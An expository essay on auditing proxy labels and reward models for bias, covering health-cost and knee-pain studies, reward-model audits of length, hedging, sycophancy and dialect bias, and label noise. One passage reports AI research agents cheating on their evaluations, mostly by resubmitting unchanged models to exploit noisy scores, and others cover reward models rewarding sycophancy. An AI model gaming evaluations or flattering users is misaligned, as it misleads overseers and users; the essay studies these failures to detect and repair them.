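For such questions, a developer could look at what happened afterwards, as the health study did when it compared scores with patients' health the following year. The developer could check whether the student passed the exam or the user regretted sending the message, but this would take months and require users' consent. Many other things also affect how a student does, so the developer would need to assign users at random to different versions of the assistant and compare the groups.

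Asking users for a second judgment in hindsight is easier than observing what happened to them, but it may reproduce the raters' errors. The Claude users who kept believing false claims the assistant had confirmed would presumably have reported that its advice was good. Public records avoid this problem where they exist. *IdeaTaste*, for example, could use the next year's papers once they were published.

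With written criteria, raters judge narrower questions than which answer is better, such as whether an answer makes a claim that its source doesn't support. A rater swayed by an answer's warmth may still get the narrow question right. Separate criteria also keep a strength in one area from hiding a failure in another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give each requirement its own threshold for this reason. In their self-driving car example, once the car imitates ordinary human driving well enough, imitating it better cannot make up for hitting obstacles.

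But a judge can read a criterion and not apply it. Under the rubric for TASTE, judges were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. AI models received the same rubric, yet when they compared two proposals written for the same question, how well the proposals answered it seemed to drive 42 percent of their verdicts. Hiding the question from the models raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

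### What becomes possible once a failure can be measured

Good measures are worth developing because they let researchers, or AI agents, work on a problem by trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and unsupported claims. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on a single processor, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

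Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. They also outscored the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure, which differed in subject, data, scoring or format. The agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The team then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This benchmark had to test the same mechanism in a different setting, since a model that lies under pressure may need a different remedy from one that follows an instruction to lie. Finally, they used Petri, a tool in which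 one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behavior and a judge model scores the result.

The best methods beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and did better under Petri in almost every comparison. When the agents had only one benchmark to work with, the improvement did not generalize, which is direct evidence for using several measures.

The scores the agents worked toward are probably somewhat inflated, because each winning method was the best of about 150 and the best of many noisy results is partly lucky. A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent had tried to exploit this luck by resubmitting an unchanged model. The unseen benchmark and Petri are better evidence. However, Claude models did the research, invented Petri's situations and judged the results, so a blind spot common to Claude models could have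 affected every stage. Chen and colleagues also caution that all these tests are proxies for behavior in real use. They add that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Petri was an independent check in the main experiment, but in another experiment the team made its score the target. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. A good Petri score in this experiment showed only that the training had reached its target, and another measure would be needed to show whether behavior had improved more generally.

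### Whether measuring misalignment is circular

The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) that this difficulty is fundamental, because nobody can measure how far a system falls short of its true objective without first formalizing that objective. Anyone who had a reliable measure could use it to design a better proxy. In LaCroix's view, nobody has such a measure for complex social and ethical tasks, so benchmarking alignment is circular and measuring degrees of misalignment is "impossible in principle." LaCroix allows that simple, well-specified tasks may be exceptions.

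A measure can be useful even when no perfect proxy exists. It can be good enough for an audit but too slow to use for training. In TASTE, each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. At that rate, one person could score 1,000 answers for an audit in about a month, but scoring a million answers for training would take them more than 80 working years.

A measure can also be accurate enough for an audit but not for training. Suppose its errors are random and as large as the real differences in quality, like those of the proxy in the best-of-16 example. Averaging over 1,000 answers in each dialect shrinks the typical error to about 0.03, small enough to reveal even a modest difference in quality between the dialects. But if a developer used the same measure to pick the best of 16 answers, half of the winner's score would be error.

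An auditor also doesn't have to formalize the whole objective. Obermeyer and colleagues had no formula for health, but they could still show that the cost label was biased. They then built a better proxy, as LaCroix says a person with such evidence would, and could still use the laboratory results to test it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua develop a more general reply. They suggest expressing an intention as a large family of specific requirements, training a system on some of them and testing it on others. The auditor can then estimate how much worse the system does on the whole family than on the requirements used in training. If every loss lies between 0 and 1 and violations are squared, their simplest method estimates this gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, using

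N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

fresh requirements and 1/ε examples of each. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, that comes to about 3,500 requirements with ten examples each, plus the same number of examples from the training requirements. More economical methods exist, but the figure gives an idea of how far current practice is from such a guarantee. Chen and colleagues had one unseen benchmark for each failure.

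The guarantee also covers only the requirements that people have described. If nobody includes one about dialect, no amount of testing will reveal the penalty. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that faithfully capture an intention remains an open problem, and LaCroix's argument still applies to it.

The reply based on cost may not last either. As AI judges get cheaper, developers will be tempted to train on measures they once reserved for audits, as happened with Petri. They can keep some measures out of training by policy, but they will have to find new measures as old ones leak into training data or become targets.

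The reply fails altogether where no reliable measure exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks of this kind. AI agents could produce compelling research with critical errors that neither they nor human reviewers notice, and developers would then be confident in a system that was not aligned. Paying the reviewers to work longer would not help if they couldn't recognize the errors. Later outcomes might expose the errors, but with a powerful system, the outcome could be the accident that the audit was supposed to prevent.

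## Running the audit: comparing cases with the same score

Once auditors have an independent measure, they can use it to compare cases from different groups that have the same score, as the health-cost researchers did. The Brookings article describes this as no harder than drawing a graph or running a regression, and the playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues gives instructions for it.

### The two comparisons

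1. Choose the groups to compare, such as Black and white patients or rural and urban ones.
2. Sort the cases by score and divide them into narrow bands, such as percentiles.
3. Within each band, average the proxy label for each group. This is the proxy comparison.
4. Within each band, average the independent measure for each group, with a margin of error. This is the target comparison.
5. Repeat the target comparison with other independent measures, and look most closely at the scores where decisions are made.

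| Average proxy at the same score | Average independent measure at the same score | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | No sign of label bias between these groups on this measure |
| Equal | Unequal | Label bias: the model predicts the label well, but the label misses the target by different amounts |
| Unequal | Unequal | The model predicts poorly for at least one group, and the label may be biased too |
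| Unequal | Equal | The score follows the target even though the proxy doesn't, or two errors happen to cancel out |

Among patients to whom the health-cost algorithm gave the same score, costs were equal across racial groups but health was not, so an auditor who compared only costs would have approved the model. The same auditor could wrongly reject a repaired model. If it predicted health perfectly, it would give equally sick patients the same score, but the Black patients among them would still cost less, and the auditor could mistake that difference for bias in the model.

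The proxy comparison is still useful for finding other faults, such as too few training examples from one group, which more data could fix.

The score bands need to be narrow. The playbook also suggests comparing everyone above a cutoff, such as the top 2 percent of patients, who get a place in a program. That comparison can show a gap in health between groups even when the score is unbiased. If one group's selected patients tend to have higher scores, they will be sicker on average even when equal scores mean equal health.

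Equal averages are also the wrong standard for some decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital on emergency triage, where a quick assessment takes few resources but missing a critical condition can be fatal. Doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the team found that the existing triage index caught these cases much better in white patients than in Black patients. A reward model that screens for dangerous answers needs the same kind of check, because missing a dangerous answer does more harm than a false alarm.

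### Short and long answers with a score of 2.0

A reward model's proxy is the raters' choices, so the proxy comparison uses pairs of answers. An auditor can check whether raters choose the higher-scoring answer as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, both when that answer is longer and when it is shorter.

Suppose the reward model passes. The auditor then collects answers that scored 2.0 and asks experts to check them. In this invented example, the experts find 80 percent of the short answers correct and 65 percent of the long ones. Long answers seem to be correct less often than short ones with the same score, so a developer who selects answers by score will accept too many long, wrong ones.

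With 50 answers of each length, a 15-point gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be luck. With 200 of each, it is about 3.4 times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce.

The questions could also explain it. Suppose length has no effect, and experts find 90 percent of answers to easy questions correct and 60 percent of answers to hard ones. If two-thirds of the short answers but only one-sixth of the long ones are responses to easy questions, then

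short: (2/3 × 90%) + (1/3 × 60%) = 80%

long: (1/6 × 90%) + (5/6 × 60%) = 65%

Comparing cases with the same score is less reliable for reward models than for most decision models, because a reward model's scores for different questions don't share a scale. A reward model could add 5 points to every answer about tax law without changing any of its predictions about which answer to a question people prefer. An auditor should therefore compare answers to the same question wherever possible.

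Other explanations concern the experts. They have more chances to find a mistake in a long answer because it makes more claims. Correctness may also be only part of the target, and a long answer with one mistake could be more useful than a short one with none.

Matched pairs help separate these explanations. The auditor takes a short answer, has someone lengthen it without adding or removing any claim, and scores both versions. The question and the claims are the same, so if the long version scores higher, length or something that came with it raises the score. If the scores are equal, the 15-point gap probably came from the questions or from what the experts counted as correct.

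Editing an answer usually changes more than one feature. A padded explanation, for example, may also be clearer or more tedious. To control for the editor's style, the auditor can have the same editor shorten the padded version again and compare the two edited versions. Matched pairs also can't show whether a feature's effect on the score is an error, so the auditor still needs the intended target and the experts' judgments.

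Editing a case to see how its score changes is less useful for auditing decision models than for auditing models that score answers. Auditors can change one entry in a patient's file, but they can't compare the new score with the patient's later health, because the edited patient doesn't exist. When they edit an answer, experts can judge the edited version.

### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong thing

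Auditors sometimes lack a good independent measure but know what a score should not predict. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a test for this situation. The idea comes from psychology, where a questionnaire for depression should measure depression better than it measures anxiety. Likewise, a model for law school admissions should predict success in law school better than it predicts an applicant's race.

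Success is hard to define, so the auditor lists permissible outcomes, such as grades and passing the bar exam, that are reasonable stand-ins for it. The auditor also names an impermissible outcome, such as race. The model should satisfy

E[loss on the impermissible outcome] > E[loss on each permissible outcome]

where E is an average over people and a lower loss means a better prediction.

The auditor first recalibrates the score for each outcome, using separate data to fit a curve that turns scores into probabilities. A person's loss on each outcome can then be the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If there are several permissible outcomes, the auditor ranks each person's losses from lowest to highest and averages the rank of the impermissible outcome across people. Shuffling each person's losses many times shows how high that average could get by chance.

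The auditor starts by assuming that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as a permissible one, and passes the model only if the data make that assumption implausible. A failure to pass is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

Coston tried the test on law school records. The model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar. Compared with these three outcomes, gender was the worst predicted for 45.7 percent of students and the best predicted for 2.4 percent, and the model passed. In the same comparison for race, race was the best predicted for 91 percent of students, and the model did not pass.

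The race result is less informative than it looks, because 93 percent of the students were white. After recalibration, an uninformative score would give every student a 93 percent chance of being white. Its loss for a white student would be −ln(0.93), or about 0.07, compared with about 0.69 for an outcome with even odds, such as above-median first-year grades. An uninformative score would therefore also have failed to pass for race.

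Better evidence comes from the AUC, a standard measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. The score separated white from non-white students (AUC 0.89) better than it predicted passing the bar (0.76), overall grades (0.65) or first-year grades (0.63). For gender, the AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

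The rarity of non-white students may also explain why a second model, which Coston had trained to conceal race, failed. Its score was less correlated with race than with any of the three permissible outcomes. The data have other weaknesses: many non-white applicants' records are incomplete, and grades depend partly on which school a student attended.

Passing the audit does not show that a model predicts the right thing. Coston makes this point with COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, using re-arrest as the permissible outcome. The score failed the test for age (being under 25) and narrowly failed the test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Had it passed the test for race, this would have shown only that the score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race, and re-arrest is itself a biased proxy for crime.

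The test could be adapted to reward models, though the version described here is a proposal, not an established method. An auditor collects pairs of answers to the same question in which one answer is correct, the other is wrong, and one is clearly longer. The longer answer should be correct in half of the pairs. The auditor shuffles the order within each pair, then tests whether the difference in scores predicts whether the first answer is correct better than it predicts whether the first answer is longer. Shuffling gives both outcomes even odds, so neither has the advantage that race had in the law school data.

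A reward model that failed the test would need a closer look, but one that passed could still favor long answers, as long as it responded more strongly to correctness than to length. The test is best for catching large failures, and matched pairs are better for measuring smaller ones.

### Audits of published reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a public ranking. To test for length bias, they had a language model solve each grade-school math problem in a set many times, then chose one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

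| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of about the same length, but it gave high scores to long ones. The newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Scoring a padded solution below a concise one is reasonable, but these models often scored a correct, padded solution below an incorrect one. An auditor who tested only for a bias toward long answers would have missed this.

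Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The share of correct answers that outscored an incorrect one fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. When both answers were wrong, the hedged one should have scored higher, but on math questions the four newer models scored the confident one higher at least 94 percent of the time.

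Their test for sycophancy used only questions on which each reward model had scored the right answer highest when no suggestion was given. When the team added a user's wrong suggestion, the models favored the suggested answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time. DeBERTa had the highest rate, but this probably overstates its sycophancy. Even when the user suggested the right answer, it favored that answer only 60 percent of the time, so any added text seems to have disturbed its scores. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case, because it favored the user's suggestion 58 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong and 99.6 percent when it was right.

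The audit also found that scores varied with the order in which a question listed its options. Scores were weakly correlated with how typical an answer was of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Because this test used ordinary answers rather than matched pairs, part of the correlation may reflect real differences in the quality of the models' writing. Most of the other tests used questions with definite answers. The team did not check whether a policy would learn the biases in training.

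In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) examined 17 reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They translated 1,843 prompts and their paired answers from a public benchmark into the dialect, using grammar and spelling rules that its speakers had checked. Translation lowered every model's accuracy at picking the benchmark's preferred answer, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

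Both answers in a pair were in the same dialect, so a fixed penalty on the dialect would have cancelled out. The drop means the reward models were worse at telling good answers from bad ones in African American Language. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model favored the refusal in mainstream English, but after translation it favored an answer that supplied a PIN.

When the team scored the same answer in both dialects, all 17 models gave the mainstream version a higher score, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The mainstream version scored higher even when the user had written in African American Language. But the translations may have caused the gap, because speakers had rated the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and a lower score might be reasonable for text that nobody would write.

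Mire and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets. Six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Tweets without a prompt are a poor match for an assistant's answers, so these results don't rule out a penalty, but they leave the size and even the direction of any effect uncertain. The loss of accuracy is the more reliable finding, although it depends on translation not having changed which answer was better.

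A higher score for mainstream English may also not always be an error. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Mire and colleagues want those speakers to decide how an assistant should talk to them. A reward model that is worse at judging answers in their dialect is faulty whichever way they decide.

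### Why standard accuracy misses bad labels

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on preference data. To test how well this check detects bad labels, Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in part of a standard dataset and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop few developers would notice.

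The scores themselves changed much more. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16 percent of labels were swapped for a small model, and about 33 percent for a larger one. The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain the difference. If raters choose answer A with probability q, and a fraction p of the labels are swapped at random, the data show A winning with probability

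q′ = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q)

For q = 0.73 and p = 0.10, q′ is about 0.68. The fitted difference in scores falls from about 1.0 to 0.77, but A still has the higher score, so a test of which answer scores higher gives the same result. With 30 percent of the labels swapped, q′ is 0.59 and the order is still unchanged.

The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the clearest preferences, the reward models kept most of their signal, but swapping the 30 percent with the weakest preferences nearly destroyed it. Real mistakes are probably more common among pairs with weak preferences, so random swapping may make reward models look more robust to labeling errors than they are.

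Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and picked the ones that the corrupted reward models scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. With half of the labels swapped, selection was no better than choosing at random. Yet the corrupted model's top score kept rising as the number of answers increased, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen what looked like steady progress. The model that scored the picks was trained on the same dataset, so the test measures the harm from swapping labels, not from any bias in the original labels.

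Raters can't be relied on to notice such errors. Wu asked 50 people to compare answers and explain their choices, and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They failed to object in 91 percent of 200 cases. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, but people found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release.

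Randomly swapped labels are a mild test because they contradict the pattern in the rest of the data. Label bias is part of that pattern, so learning it raises a reward model's accuracy on those labels. Statistical tests can detect swapped labels, but Wu's tests require either several trained models or a clean reference, and a developer whose raters share a bias has no clean reference.

### When nobody knows which groups to compare

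Auditors of decision models usually start by listing the groups to compare. Some groups are defined by legally protected characteristics such as race, sex and disability, and people who work with a system can suggest others, such as patients who speak little English. If the records omit race, auditors can estimate it from surnames and addresses accurately enough to compare groups, but not to classify individuals.

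The main difference between the two kinds of audit is that an auditor of a reward model has no such list. Length, hedging and dialect are obvious candidates because earlier researchers have already found them. But a reward model could also favor answers that mention a particular country or end with a question, and an auditor who didn't think to compare those answers with others would miss the bias.

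One response is to search the preference data for features nobody has named in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. For each pair of answers, they converted both to lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks these differences into a few recurring features. It learned 32 features per dataset, about four of which applied to any one pair. One AI model described each feature in words, and a second checked the descriptions against new pairs. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

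The search found preferences that few developers would want to train on. On LMArena, a website where users choose between answers from two AI models, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The team read examples and found that many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. Raters in another dataset, HH-RLHF, favored refusals of violent or illegal requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains the reward model on contradictory preferences.

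In a third dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chances by 34 points. Most of the dataset's raters were centrist or left-leaning, and a closer look suggested that they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to what users had asked. A reward model might still learn to penalize the topic even when it is relevant. Examples like this show why someone has to read the data before calling a feature a bias.

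Movva and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations and that raters may have been responding to something else. The features captured only about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict. The team also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the method as they used it could not detect a preference for well-written wrong answers.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches the reward model instead of the data. It trains a language model to compare two answers with different scores and suggest specific behaviors that might explain the gap. To check a suggestion, another model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

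The team tried this on three reward models. Between 38 and 48 percent of the explainer's suggestions passed both checks, depending on the reward model and the version of the explainer. The pass rate was 35 to 38 percent for suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 20 percent for those from an older method that relies on a fixed list of attributes. Even the best explainer's suggestions failed at least one check more than half the time, so auditors should treat them as leads to test. A suggestion that passes identifies a feature that raises the score, but someone still has to decide whether that feature should raise it.

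An auditor can also look for the effects of a bias in the trained policy. Diff Mining, a method by Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), compares a model before and after fine-tuning. It runs both versions on ordinary text and lists the words that fine-tuning made more likely, even in passages unrelated to the new behavior. When researchers planted biases in models, the lists pointed to more than a third of those biases. For comparison, Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams searched for 52 hidden reward-model biases, and some teams failed after tens of hours of work.

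Searching widely produces false positives. An auditor who tests 40 harmless features at the usual 5 percent level will flag about two of them by chance. Coston uses Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests. With 40 features, the smallest p-value would need to be below 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The auditor could instead search one half of the data and test whatever turns up on the other half. Neither method helps with a feature that the search never produced, so a clean audit of a reward model covers only the kinds of answer that a person or program selected for comparison.

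### Access and responsibility

Both comparisons need scores and outcomes but not the model's code, weights or inputs. According to the Brookings article, this is an advantage for regulators, since companies can keep their trade secrets and regulators don't have to understand every way a model might go wrong.

Outcomes are often hard for an outside auditor of a decision model to get, because they are in private records about real people. An auditor of a reward model can write new answers and hire experts to judge them, and needs the developer only for the scores. The reward models that Fein, Mire, He and their colleagues audited are public, so the researchers could compute the scores themselves. A company with a private reward model could score an auditor's answers without revealing how the model works. The auditor should keep the experts' verdicts secret so that the company can't train on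 them before the test.

The proxy comparison and the search by Movva and colleagues require preference data, and Diff Mining requires word probabilities from both the policy and the model it was trained from. An auditor with access only to the finished assistant may find that it flatters people, but can't tell whether the reward model, the example answers or some other part of training caused this.

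Audits also need someone inside the organization who knows what the model predicts. The playbook describes a health system where the head of a team calls its software a "risk engine" and, when asked what it predicts, answers "risk." The software actually predicts cost, a fact found only in the developer's promotional material.

The Brookings article recommends that every organization keep an inventory of its algorithms, recording where each one came from, who owns it, whom it serves, what it should predict and what it actually predicts. One named steward would be responsible for bias in all of them. The playbook recommends that the steward be a senior executive with a say in strategy, advised by a varied group that includes people the algorithms affect. One health plan formed such a group with doctors, employers and patients.

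AI developers could keep the same kind of record for reward models. The record would be more useful if it also included who rated the answers, what instructions they had, and which policies trained on the scores. If it listed the features that auditors have already compared, the next auditor could see which features nobody has compared yet.

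## Changing the labels and other repairs

The team that audited the health-cost algorithm repaired it by training on a different label, which was possible because hospitals already recorded patients' illnesses. AI developers seldom already have a better label, so they may have to collect one, or keep the old labels and change something else.

| Repair | When it is apt | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
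| Replace the label | Someone records, or could record, a quantity closer to the intended target | Enough cases with the new label to train a model |
| Combine several labels | Each label misses a different part of the target | A defensible weight for each label |
| Correct the old label statistically | Better labels are out of reach, but auditors know the size and pattern of the error | An independent measure for a sample of cases |
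| Change who judges, what they see or what instructions they follow | People or AI models produce the labels, and the audit shows what misleads them | New judgments, and a check that judges follow the instructions |
| Adjust the finished scores | The bias comes from one identifiable feature, and retraining is expensive | Matched pairs that isolate the feature, and sometimes the model's weights |
| Retrain on edited answers | The audit has named features that raise scores without improving answers | Edited pairs in which the better answer is still clear |

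### Asking patients instead of radiologists

The health-cost case is an imperfect precedent for preference data because its label comes from medical bills, not human opinions. Knee X-rays are a closer precedent because their usual label is an expert's judgment.

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 by its appearance on an X-ray, using a standard scale that dates from 1957. Obermeyer points out in *Algorithms Can Fight Bias* that the original studies examined coal miners in Lancashire, England, and did not mention their race or sex. Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Many researchers had inferred that the extra pain came from outside the knee, perhaps from stress, which would call for different treatment. But the grades might instead have missed something inside the knee.

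Developers of medical AI typically train a model to match radiologists, but even a model that matched them perfectly would miss whatever they miss. Obermeyer calls this "exactly what we don't want to do." In a study published in 2021, Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and three colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported. They used X-rays of 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each person had also answered questions about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, and the answers gave a score from 0 (worst) to 100. The network's only input was the X-rays. The team trained it on data from 2,877 of these people and tested it on the other 1,295.

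In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. The researchers then used two measures of knee damage to calculate how much of this gap remained between patients with equal damage.

| Measure of damage held constant | Remaining gap | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
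| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network's prediction also explained 32 percent of the gap between lower- and higher-income patients, compared with 16 percent for the grades. Even with MRI, a better scan, the radiologists' readings explained only 2 percent of the racial gap. MRI images were available for about a fifth of the records.

The network still predicted individual patients' pain poorly, accounting for 16 percent of the variation between patients, compared with 10 percent for the grades. But the difference could affect who gets surgery, since surgeons operate more often on knees with higher grades. When the team replaced the grades with the network's predictions and kept the number of severe cases the same, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery rose from 11 to 22 percent. This was a simulation, so the team didn't observe surgeons' decisions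 or find out whether the additional operations would have relieved anyone's pain.

The new label, patients' pain, helped even when the training data included no Black patients, but much less. A network trained on such data explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, while networks trained on mixed groups of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much.

### Reported pain is also a proxy

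Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, observe that the study treats reported pain as the ground truth and locates its cause inside the knee without a causal explanation. Stress and isolation can make the same injury hurt more. Even an honest report measures how much a patient suffers, but a surgeon needs to know how much of that suffering an operation would relieve.

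The best answer to this objection is that the network's only input was the X-ray. Stress may worsen a patient's reported pain, but if it doesn't affect the image, the network can't learn to predict that part of the report. Restricting the inputs therefore filtered out some of the new label's errors.

The filter works only if the image contains no other information related to pain, and X-rays contain a surprising amount of information. Dartmouth Health describes an experiment with knee X-rays from the same national collection, in which AI models predicted whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where 0.5 is chance. Knee anatomy doesn't show whether a person avoids beans, so the models must have relied on incidental patterns in the data. A network trained to predict pain could similarly rely on clues to a patient's race or income.

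Pierson's team had checked for such shortcuts. The network's predictions were only slightly less related to pain when patients of the same race, income and education were compared. The network also beat the grades at sites it had not trained on, although it explained only 31 percent of the racial gap there on average. Among people who reported the same pain at the start, those with a prediction one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain later. These checks make it unlikely that the network relied wholly on shortcuts, but they can't rule out that it relied on them partly, because nobody knows which features of the knee it uses.

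Grote and Keeling also consider that such a network may be less accurate for white patients, which they acknowledge is speculative. They would still allow its use as long as the final decisions are fair, because a doctor reviews the prediction before deciding on treatment. A reward model's scores train the policy directly, without a similar human check.

A contractor who compares two answers is, like the radiologist, judging someone else's problem from the outside. The user corresponds to the patient, but replacing contractors' choices with users' ratings could make a reward model worse, since users tend to rate flattery highly. Users also usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, whereas the patients were already in pain when they filled in the questionnaire.

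### Judging an answer after its consequences

Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) try to fix this timing problem in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict whether it will work, and the advice can distort that prediction. For example, a shopping assistant might falsely tell a customer that a cheap television has the feature they want. The customer would be pleased until the television arrived without it. Honestly saying that no television in the shop has the feature might get a lower rating at first but a higher one a week later.

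Waiting a week for every label would be slow, so Liang and colleagues have an AI model simulate what happens after the advice is given. The rater sees the simulated outcome before judging the advice. The researchers tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Policies trained on these judgments served users' goals better than policies trained on immediate judgments, both in simulations and in a study with people.

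The simulator is now a possible source of error. It is easy to simulate the discovery that a television lacks a feature, but much harder to simulate how two sisters will get on a month after a furious message. If the simulator reflects the raters' belief that people benefit from agreement, its simulated users will be grateful for flattery, and the new labels will repeat the old bias. A developer could check for this by comparing a sample of simulated outcomes with what happened to real users.

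Evaluators of coding models have similarly changed what counts as success. Many benchmarks accept a repair if it passes a set of tests, but METR found that project maintainers would have rejected many repairs that passed. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. This standard is closer to what members of a software project want, which is code they can work with for years.

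However, it brings back human taste. Maintainers can disagree about style, reject a working repair because they dislike its approach, or overlook a bug that a test would catch. Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer is better evidence of a good change than either result alone.

### Combining and correcting labels

When developers combine labels into one number, the result inherits each label's bias in proportion to its weight. An index that weights cost and an unbiased measure of illness equally still carries half of the cost label's bias. The manufacturer of the health-cost algorithm repaired it with an index of this general kind.

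Pierson's team combined labels differently, training a network to predict reported pain and, as a secondary task, 19 features that radiologists record, including the standard grade. The secondary task steered the network toward medically relevant parts of the image. But the team used only the pain prediction to measure severity, so radiologists' opinions had no fixed weight in the result.

If nobody can collect a better label, an analyst may be able to correct the old one. The health system in the earlier example spends $1,000 per unit of need on group A and $800 on group B, and admits patients whose predicted spending reaches $4,500. A group B patient with 5 units of need is predicted to cost $4,000 and misses the cutoff. Dividing group B's bills by 0.8 raises that prediction to $5,000, the same as for an equally sick patient in group A, so the patient qualifies. If the analyst wrongly used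 a ratio of 0.9, the result would be $4,444, still below the cutoff. Finding the right ratio requires an independent measure of need for at least a sample of patients, because it can't be calculated from the bills alone.

The same approach can repair random mistakes in preference data. If raters click the wrong button in a known share p of comparisons, and the records show an answer winning with probability q′, then the true probability is

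q = (q′ − p) / (1 − 2p)

With p at 0.10, a recorded 68.4 percent becomes 73 percent. But the formula assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every comparison, so it can make label bias worse when they are not. Suppose raters choose a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one 60 percent of the time because they find it convincing. The formula would raise this to 62.5 percent, because it treats the choices of the correct answer as slips.

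Gaebler, Isley and colleagues note in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) that most existing remedies for label bias, other than collecting better labels, depend on assumptions of this sort. Some methods give certain records more weight in training, and others change the training objective to allow for different error rates in different groups. These methods are reasonable when an audit has measured the error, but risky when an analyst has to guess it.

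### Scoring answers against a written rubric

Preference data show which answer won but not why. Gaebler and colleagues tried to make the reasons visible by building a reward from separate criteria. They used an AI model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its assistant Claude into 329 of them, such as overstating certainty, helping with harmful acts, and giving excessively harsh feedback. Most of their experiments needed only 89. A judge model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

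r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

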